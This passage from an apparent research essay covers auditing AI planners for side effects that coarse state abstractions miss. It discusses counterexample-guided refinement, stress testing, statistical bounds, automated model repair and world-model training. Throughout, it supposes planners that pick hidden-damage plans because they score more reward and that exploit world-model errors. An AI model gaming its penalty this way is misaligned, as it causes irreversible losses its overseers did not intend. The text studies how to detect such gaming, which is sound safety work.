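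For software agents, the designer can run the plan in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, then try to restore the earlier state and compare the result with the original. Success proves that a way back exists, at least for the variables compared, but failure doesn't prove that none exists, because another procedure might have worked. Corso and colleagues note a related asymmetry: one run can show that a forbidden event happens, but showing that a desired event never happens takes a formal argument. Dokme, Avsian and Heck had this problem with 57 of their 129 agent errors, which they could neither correct nor prove uncorrectable. An auditor should probably treat such cases as irreversible until someone finds a way back.

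People can also act as the finer model. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's state is the same whether or not an ambulance is approaching, so it keeps driving in both cases. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that maps to it:

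$$B(s_{sim})=1 \iff \exists\, s_{real}\mapsto s_{sim}:\ A\big(s_{real},\,\pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big)=1$$

A is a person's judgment of the action, with 1 meaning unacceptable. A single bad label proves a blind spot exists, but no number of good labels can rule one out, because a person might still judge the action unacceptable in another real state that looks identical to the agent.

Because labels take a lot of work to collect, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabeled states. In two games, it predicted them better than the comparison methods, and the agent could use it to decide when to ask for help. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent records. For example, an agent that can't recognize ambulances may still record a vehicle's size and color. For the robot, the route it took could help predict blind spots.

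The form of the feedback also matters, because a person who corrects the robot identifies an unacceptable action directly, while one who only demonstrates the task shows what they would have done, and a different action might have been just as good. Demonstrations can also miss a danger altogether, since a careful person may never go near it.

### The loop, run on the three routes

The whole procedure has six steps:

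1. Search for the plan with the largest concrete penalty among those with an abstract penalty of at most ε.
2. Replay the plan in the finer model and measure what changed.
3. Look for a way back, using everything the robot could use.
4. Decide whether anybody has a reason to prefer the earlier state.
5. If so, refine the abstraction by adding a variable or splitting a group.
6. Recompute the penalties and search again.

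In the example of the robot going from room A to room B, the four-state model omits the archive. With ε = 0, scratching the box is ruled out because its abstract penalty is 0.5. Destroying the archive, taking the harmless route and staying in A all have an abstract penalty of 0, but their concrete penalties are 0.5, 0 and 0 respectively. The search therefore returns the archive route, with a gap of 0.5. The replay shows that the archive is destroyed. No sequence of actions restores it, and the owner wants it, so the designer adds the archive variable to the model.

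The refined model has all eight states, so a second search finds only gaps of 0, and the planner chooses the harmless route once β exceeds 6.

With a lower β, the refinement only replaces one kind of damage with another. At β = 3, the planner destroyed the archive before the refinement. Now it scratches the box, because that route scores 7.5, while the archive route scores 6.5 and the harmless route scores 6. The designer therefore has to choose β again after every refinement.

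If the archive had held only duplicate parking receipts, the designer would have stopped at the fourth step without changing the model. The finding would still be worth recording, because the originals may burn later.

How the designer refines the abstraction also affects how quickly the gap shrinks. The robot that can delete any of ten copies of the archive has a penalty that distinguishes only "copies exist" from "no copies". The search returns the plan that deletes nine copies, with a gap of 9/11. The smallest refinement that catches this plan gives "exactly one copy" its own state. The next search then returns the plan that deletes eight copies, with a gap of 8/11, and the designer could continue this way for several more rounds. If the designer instead splits "copies exist" into one to five copies and six to ten copies, the worst remaining plan deletes four copies, and the gap drops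 to 4/11 in one round.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Model checkers have used a loop like this for decades. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a program that starts with a coarse model containing every concrete path and usually some extra ones. The program checks a claim about all paths in this model. If the claim holds there, it also holds in the concrete system and the program stops. If the claim fails, the program produces a path that violates it, called a counterexample, and replays that path in the concrete system. If the path exists there, the program has found a real error. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program finds where the path breaks off, splits the abstract state responsible and starts again.

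Their small example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstract model merges green and yellow into "go". The claim to check is that the light always turns red again, which is true of the real light. But green leads to yellow, so in the abstract model "go" can lead back to itself, and the light can stay there forever. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false alarm.

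Clarke and colleagues also tried the method on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 350 variables, which two existing tools had failed to verify. Their program abstracted 144 of the variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error. They proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds it efficiently in general, so the program uses a reasonably coarse one. For claims whose counterexamples are single paths or loops, the procedure always ends by either proving the claim or finding a real error.

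Clarke and colleagues' checker starts with an alarm in the abstract model, tests whether it is false, and refines the model to remove false alarms. The side-effect audit instead starts with a plan that raises no alarm, checks whether one is missing, and refines the model to add penalties. If a designer gave the checker the four-state model and asked whether the box stays clean on the archive route, it would answer yes in the first round and never refine the model.

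The first abstraction merges only values that no condition in the program or the specification distinguishes, so it would include the archive if the specification mentioned it. If neither the program nor the specification mentions the archive, the procedure will never add it.

Both kinds of loop can use the same repair. A false recovery route is a spurious path, so the auditor can replay the supposed route back from the locking room, see that it breaks off at "in a side room", and split that group. This doesn't work for the archive, because every path the four-state model predicts really exists. There, the new distinction has to come from the concrete penalty or from a person.

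*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to models with probabilities, where even finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes how a checker can use the logical reason for a path's failure to decide which distinction to add. It also notes that removing one spurious path may leave others of a different length, which take further rounds to remove.

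The method in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) ranks groups of states by how much their members differ, then splits the top few to produce groups whose members have similar estimated value for the task. This is a sensible use of a limited number of splits, but it would leave the archive states merged because they have the same value for the robot's delivery.

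### Three ways to search

If the finer model is small, the auditor can check every plan. The three-route example needs only a handful of calculations. An exhaustive check is the only search that can prove the finer model contains no worse plan. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that exhaustive methods scale badly, so engineers who use them often simplify the system first. In a side-effect audit, that simplification may drop the very variable the audit needs to find.

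Falsification searches directly for failures instead of trying to prove there are none. Random simulation is often too slow for this. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, aircraft using ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, came dangerously close in roughly one encounter in 5,700. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X with adaptive stress testing, which treats the simulator as a black box and uses a tree search to choose the simulator's random inputs. The search scores each simulated encounter, adding a bonus for a near-collision or, if there is none, subtracting points in proportion to the miss distance. Likely disturbances also score higher than unlikely ones.

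The differential version is close to a search for penalty gaps. It runs two simulators on the same random inputs, one with ACAS X and the other with the older system, TCAS. The search gets a bonus if the ACAS X run ends in a near-collision and loses the same amount if the TCAS run does, so it looks for encounters that only ACAS X handles badly. A side-effect auditor could put the concrete model in the first simulator and the abstract model in the second, then reward a high penalty in the concrete model and a low penalty in the abstract one.

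Such a search works best when a partly completed plan already increases the gap. In the ten-copies example, each of the first nine deletions adds 1/11 to the gap, so the search can move step by step toward the worst plan. In the four-state model, the gap for the archive jumps straight from 0 to 0.5, so the search can find that route only by chance. The auditor could add a small bonus for any change in a variable that the abstract model omits, but the search would then also return many trivial findings.

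The third option is to run the deployed planner on realistic tasks and replay the plans it chooses. Tian and colleagues did this with their robot planners, and suggest that a first test needs only about 50 problems. This method tests the plans the planner would choose, whereas a separate searcher may spend its time on damage the planner would never do. But the results depend on the settings. With β at 1, a planner using the four-state model scratches the box, because that scores 8.5 and the archive route scores 8, and the audit finds nothing hidden. With β at 3, the same planner destroys the archive. An auditor using this method should therefore try a range of penalty weights and rewards, including ones that nobody plans to use yet.

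| Search | What a hidden loss proves | What finding nothing proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | The abstract penalty misses this loss | The finer model contains no such plan |
| Random plans | The abstract penalty misses this loss | Such plans are rare among random ones |
| Falsification or stress testing | The abstract penalty misses this loss | This search failed within its budget |
| Deployed planner | The planner chooses this damage | The planner rarely does such damage on similar tasks |

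All the entries in the last column apply only to losses that the finer model can represent.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor replays 1,000 random plans with no abstract penalty and none does hidden damage. If a fraction p of such plans did damage, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% when

$$p > 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%$$

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of random plans do hidden damage. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of plans.

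We can infer almost nothing from this limit about which plan an optimizer would pick. Suppose that exactly 0.3% of plans do damage and that these plans outscore all the clean ones. A planner that samples 1,000 plans then has a 95% chance of drawing at least one damaging plan and choosing it. This figure equals the confidence level because the planner samples as many plans as the auditor, who had only a 5% chance of missing every damaging plan. As with the railroad switches, a planner that computes the exact maximum would find a damaging plan however rare it was.

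A clean result from the deployed planner is stronger evidence. If the planner does no hidden damage in 1,000 independently drawn tasks, the 0.3% limit applies to its actual choices, as long as the task distribution, the planner and β stay the same. Even so, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could cause about two permanent losses a week and still be consistent with the test. To lower the limit to one loss in a million deliveries, the auditor would need about three million clean runs.

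Both limits assume that the replay detects every loss. If it detects only half of them, the 0.3% limit becomes 0.6%. If it can't detect some kind of loss, the test sets no limit on that kind.

Corso and colleagues write that engineers commonly deem a system safe if testing finds no failure after exploring enough of the possible disturbances. That is reasonable for wind and sensor noise, which aren't especially likely to produce the cases that testers missed. But a planner can select those cases whenever they bring more reward.

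When a guided search finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret because the search isn't a random sample. The designer could test how reliable the search is by planting faults. For example, they could remove the box variable as well as the archive, run the search, and see whether it finds the route that scratches the box. A search that finds 18 of 20 planted omissions deserves more trust than one that finds three, but only for omissions that resemble the planted ones. The test is therefore less informative about omissions nobody would think to plant, which are the ones that most need finding.

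### Automatic repair

Once an audit finds a fault, a program may be able to fix the model. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tests this on planning models written in a standard language. A user supplies some plans that should work and some that should fail, and a language model edits the planning model to fit them. The false way out of the locking room could be one of the plans that should fail. The best language model scored 0.87 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. But its repaired models passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. When the language model was shown the test runs, the best setting still reached only 92%. Because repairs can leave faults behind, a designer who lets a program repair the abstraction has to run the audit again afterward.

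*PatchWorld* (2026) makes that rerun part of the repair. Its world models are programs. A language model receives up to 16 cases that the current program predicted wrongly and proposes several replacements. The system accepts a replacement only if it scores better on a larger set of recorded cases, which rejects a patch that fixes the displayed failures but breaks something else. *Agent2World* (2025) has a team of agents write new tests for each world model and run it in simulation, since fixed checks miss errors that appear only when the program runs.

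Other systems learn the abstraction itself. Language-model agents usually keep their full history of observations and actions. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) searches for short programs that replace this history with a small state. When an agent using such a state fails too often, a second language model compares its runs with those of a full-history agent, identifies the missing information, and requests a repair. A program qualifies if the agent keeps at least 90% of the original success rate while reading less text. In ten families of household and science tasks, the learned states cut the text the agent read by up to 71%, though in one family it grew by 5%. Success on new instances didn't differ systematically from the full-history agent's.

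This is nearly the audit loop, except that task success is the only test. For picking up and placing objects, the learned program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is holding and a few similar items. The search favors programs that drop everything else, including any vase or archive that doesn't affect the task, so the resulting state would be a poor basis for a side-effect penalty. One could also require a qualifying program to reproduce the full model's penalties on test plans. Chittepu and colleagues didn't try this, but their states are readable programs, so it is easy to check what a given state leaves out.

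### Training a world model on its own errors

Learned world models have no list of variables to extend, so designers repair them by further training. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that adjust a whole sequence of actions a little at a time, always in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. They measure how far such a planner fools itself by the model-simulator gap:

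$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

The first term is the distance to the goal after running the plan in the simulator, and the second is the distance the world model predicted. Like the penalty gap, this measure subtracts the abstract model's figure from a more detailed one. In a maze task, the planner kept reducing the predicted distance but not the true distance, so the gap grew as planning went on.

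They tried two repairs. Online world modeling is close to the audit loop. It runs the planner, replays its plan in the simulator, adds what really happened to the training data, and trains the model again. Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. It takes recorded steps and looks for the small changes to the embedding z and the action a that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model to predict correctly despite them:

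$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\ a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the predictor, and δ_z and δ_a are the changes, which must stay below a set size. The table gives success rates with replanning. CEM is the sampling planner that Tian and colleagues also tested.

| Task | Gradient planner, no repair | Online | Adversarial | CEM, no repair |
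|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

After adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. On two tasks with rope and loose grains, it matched CEM or scored one point lower.

The online version's failure is the more interesting result for an audit. Replaying the planner's mistakes and training on them didn't help on two of three tasks, and it didn't shrink the gap in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't fix the problem. They attribute the adversarial version's success to smoother predictions, which leave fewer false optima where a planner can get stuck. Retraining worked better for Tian and colleagues on Wall, but only after they traced the failures to a particular error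 in the recorded positions.

Adversarial training can't restore a variable that the encoder omits, because the encoder stays fixed and its own embeddings are the training targets. If the encoder gives an intact archive and a destroyed one the same embedding, the prediction error is 0 in both cases, so there is nothing for training to correct.

The method might even make some irreversible events harder to predict. It teaches the model that a slightly different action leads to the same outcome, which is wrong when a slightly harder push tips the cup over. Agrawal and colleagues measured progress toward goals, not side effects, so their results don't show whether this happens. They report that training with changes that are too large makes planning worse, and they haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

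### Objections and replies

An auditor's search can miss plans that a stronger planner later finds. In the maze task of Agrawal and colleagues, CEM produced practically no gap between model and simulator, even though it used the same world model that the gradient planner exploited. An auditor who searched only with CEM would have passed that model. *WMAttack* (2026), which automates the search for ways to disrupt agents that use world models, also found more damaging attacks than random search did. Auditors can reduce the problem by searching with every planner the robot might use, with a larger budget than the robot will have, and by repeating the audit whenever the planner improves. They can't remove it this way, because a clean result with today's planner doesn't guarantee one with next year's.

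A designer who keeps revising an abstraction until it passes an audit also selects for faults that the audit misses. Suppose an audit misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and the designer makes 20 revisions, none of which fixes it. If the audits are independent, the chance that at least one revision passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A final audit that played no part in the revisions would still catch the fault 90% of the time.

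So some tests have to stay hidden from the designer until the end, and they should be of a different kind from the ones the designer has seen. If earlier rounds uncovered an archive, another archive in a different room tests very little, while a water tank or somebody's unsaved work tests more. Each held-out test can also be used only once, because after the designer has refined the model in response to it, passing it again is no evidence about other faults.

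Refinement also has drawbacks. Each new yes-or-no variable quadruples the size of the reachability table, so ten of them multiply it by about a million. Variables that people don't care about also dilute the penalty, as the dust specks did. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a robot that learns a new feature after every failure keeps enlarging its description and starts to learn from accidental correlations. The paper proposes first checking whether the feature is missing or the robot has it but learned it badly. An auditor can make the same check, because a second archive variable won't help if the model already has one and the sensor misreads the archive in dim light.

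The finer model may omit the same things as the abstract one, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If the eight-state model also left out the archive, every gap would be 0 and the abstraction would appear perfect. Designers who build both models from the same documents and assumptions will tend to make the same omissions in both. It helps to use sources that fail in different ways, such as a sandbox copied from the real system or a person who works in the building. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this point about sensors, since lidar measures shape but not color and a camera records color but not depth.

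People can also reveal a missing variable without naming it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot tries to explain a person's physical corrections with the features it has. If no combination of them explains the corrections well, its confidence falls below a threshold and it asks the person to teach it a new feature. Suppose the archive's owner keeps pushing the robot away from the archive route. Neither the robot's location nor the box explains this, so the robot would stop and ask. This works only if the owner is there before the robot first takes the route.
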